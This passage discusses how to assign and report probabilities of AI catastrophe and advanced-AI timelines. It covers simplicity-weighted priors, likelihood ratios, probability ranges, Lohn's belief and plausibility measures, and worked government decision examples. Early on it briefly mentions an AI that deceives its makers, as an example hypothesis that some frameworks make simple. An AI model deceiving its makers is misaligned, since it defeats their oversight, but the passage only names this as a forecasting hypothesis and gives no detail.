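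1. Rival views of AI fit everything observed so far about equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.
2. A ratio that close to 1 hardly moves a person's starting odds.
3. Her starting odds depend on which hypotheses her framework makes simple, since people reasonably give simple hypotheses more weight.
4. Frameworks differ about what is simple, and the evidence doesn't favour one framework over another.
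5. Her final probability therefore depends mainly on the framework she chose.

The essay makes the third step precise by measuring a hypothesis's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each extra bit of length halves the hypothesis's starting weight. One framework might need only a few words to describe an AI that deceives its makers but a long translation to describe institutions adapting to AI, while another might do the reverse.

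Averaging over many models doesn't remove the disagreement between frameworks, because changing the framework changes the weights of whole groups of models together. Suppose a group of high-risk models gives catastrophe a 90% chance and a low-risk group gives it 5%. If one framework makes the high-risk group five bits simpler, that group starts with odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1, and the average is 87%. If another framework makes the low-risk group five bits simpler, the average is 8%. Two people using these frameworks have averaged the same models and seen the same evidence, but one would need ten more bits of evidence, a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, to reach the other's starting odds.

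How far two people's answers can differ depends on how hard it is to translate one framework into the other. Frameworks that are easy to translate can't produce very different answers, so the essay doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other.

### Whether the argument applies to timelines

The later steps depend on the first, that the likelihood ratio stays close to 1, and for some pairs of rival views it doesn't. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year on one view and almost zero on another. A thousand safe years would then have a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, on the first view, and would favour the second by about 23,000 to 1. The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting weights in place therefore fails for this pair.

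The essay's claim does hold if neither view predicts danger during the period in question. One person might think that AI will be harmless until it far surpasses people and will then kill everyone, while another thinks AI will always be safe. Both expect safe years before that point, so those years don't favor either view. Only an earlier sign on which the two views differ, such as the agreed precursors that the essay recommends, could distinguish them in time.

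Timeline models are usually easier to separate, because the passing of time provides evidence. If advanced AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the likelihood ratio will be 90 / 30 = 3 in favour of the slow model. Spread evenly over the nine years from 2027, this is a factor of about 1.13 for each year without advanced AI, or 1.44 after three years. This evidence builds slowly, but forecasts of revenue, automated coding or research uplift can add to it if the models disagree about them.

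Some timeline disputes fit the argument for a while. The two growth curves differed by only 6% after nine months, so a modeller would still have favoured whichever one she favoured at the start. The same goes for people who predict the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. In these cases the starting weights matter until the forecasts diverge.

The essay also examines the common definition of an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite record can establish that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later, so any computer program that must eventually give a verdict will misclassify some possible futures. The essay argues that reducing these errors requires more and more detail that neither calculation nor data can supply. A forecast of AGI by 2035 avoids this problem if it has a deadline and a judge. The definition in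 the 2023 adversarial collaboration also avoids it by setting a limit of a million years, though nobody can wait that long to score a forecast.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

Instead of choosing starting weights, a forecaster can report a range of probabilities. Defenders of imprecise probability say that her numbers shouldn't be more precise than her reasons. If she has good grounds for rejecting 2060 as her median date for AGI but none for choosing among the years from 2034 to 2038, they think she should report all the medians in that range. A range of medians is different from an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2070, which can come from a single precise forecast.

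They accept that good forecasters have successfully used intuition to predict elections and wars, but they don't think this shows that forecasters can use intuition to distinguish a 40% chance of AGI from a 50% chance. Those forecasters got regular feedback on similar questions, and nobody has had feedback on AGI.

New evidence can shift a range without narrowing it. Suppose the government reports a 10% to 70% probability that advanced AI will arrive by 2035, and then something happens that is twice as likely if it will as if it won't. Doubling the odds at each end gives 18% to 82%, which is slightly wider than before. After two more such events, the range is 47% to 95%.

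Lohn also recommends two numbers, but his describe the evidence. Alongside Belief he reports Plausibility, which is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against a claim. For the die with three visible faces, the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only the two blank faces rule a star out. Lohn shows that a 25% probability of AI catastrophe can come from very different assessments:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
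|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The probability is the share of the evidence that points to catastrophe, so it doesn't show how much is unknown. A policymaker would probably want to know which row an expert had in mind, and Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

But reporting these numbers doesn't solve the problem of combining forecasts. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's 100% represents ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest represents evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% under one standard rule and 4.2% under another. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results.

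The usual objection to ranges is that people still have to act. Someone who puts the chance of advanced AI arriving by 2035 at 10% to 70% might be offered a 35-cent ticket that pays $1 if it does. The ticket is worth 10 cents at the bottom of her range and 70 cents at the top, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to buy it. If she accepts only bets that look good throughout her range, she will refuse this ticket. She will also refuse a 35-cent ticket that pays $1 if advanced AI doesn't arrive by 2035, since that could be worth as little as 30 cents. Yet buying both tickets would cost 70 cents and pay $1 for certain.

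A defender can answer that she should consider the two tickets together, and the pair is a good buy at every probability in her range. This works if she knows both offers are coming. If the second is a surprise, she needs a further rule to decide about the first, even if she refuses it.

### Decisions at 10% and at 70%

Whether the government needs a single number depends on the decision. Suppose one plan costs $50 million and would save $1 billion if advanced AI arrives by the end of 2035, but nothing otherwise. The plan is worth its cost if the probability of arrival by then is above 5% (50 / 1,000). A second plan would save the same amount but costs $370 million, so its threshold is 37%.

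| Probability of arrival | Expected saving | $50 million plan | $370 million plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (slow model) | $100 million | Yes | No |
| 34% (geometric mean) | $340 million | Yes | No |
| 40% (arithmetic mean) | $400 million | Yes | Yes |
| 70% (fast model) | $700 million | Yes | Yes |

Supporters of both models can agree on the first plan without settling anything else, and so can a strict frequentist who refuses to put weights on models, because each model's figure is above 5%. For the second plan, the answer depends on the method of averaging. If the weights are the government's credences in the two models, it should use the arithmetic mean. With equal weights, the plan's expected saving is half of $700 million plus half of $100 million, which is the $400 million in the 40% row.

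If the government has only a range, it might choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Buying the second plan when the probability is 10% wastes $270 million on average, and rejecting it when the probability is 70% loses $330 million, so the government should buy it under this rule. If the government instead required the plan to pay for itself at every probability in the range, it should reject it. Neither rule requires weighting the models, but each reflects an attitude to risk that some people will reject.

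The government may also be able to delay. Suppose it can pay $40 million to keep the second plan available until 2030, and will know by then which model is right. If the fast model is right, the government buys the plan and gains $700 million − $370 million − $40 million = $290 million on average. If the slow model is right, the government doesn't buy the plan and loses the $40 million. With equal weights on the two models, delaying is worth $125 million, compared with $30 million for buying the plan now. The advantage of delaying shrinks if the evidence in 2030 is still unclear, or if advanced AI might arrive before the plan is ready.

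A more general approach is to find the best policy for each probability. According to a footnote in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom does this in a paper on when to build superintelligence, varying the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 99%. For the second plan, the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the 37% threshold, so the government's advisers don't have to agree on the exact figure.
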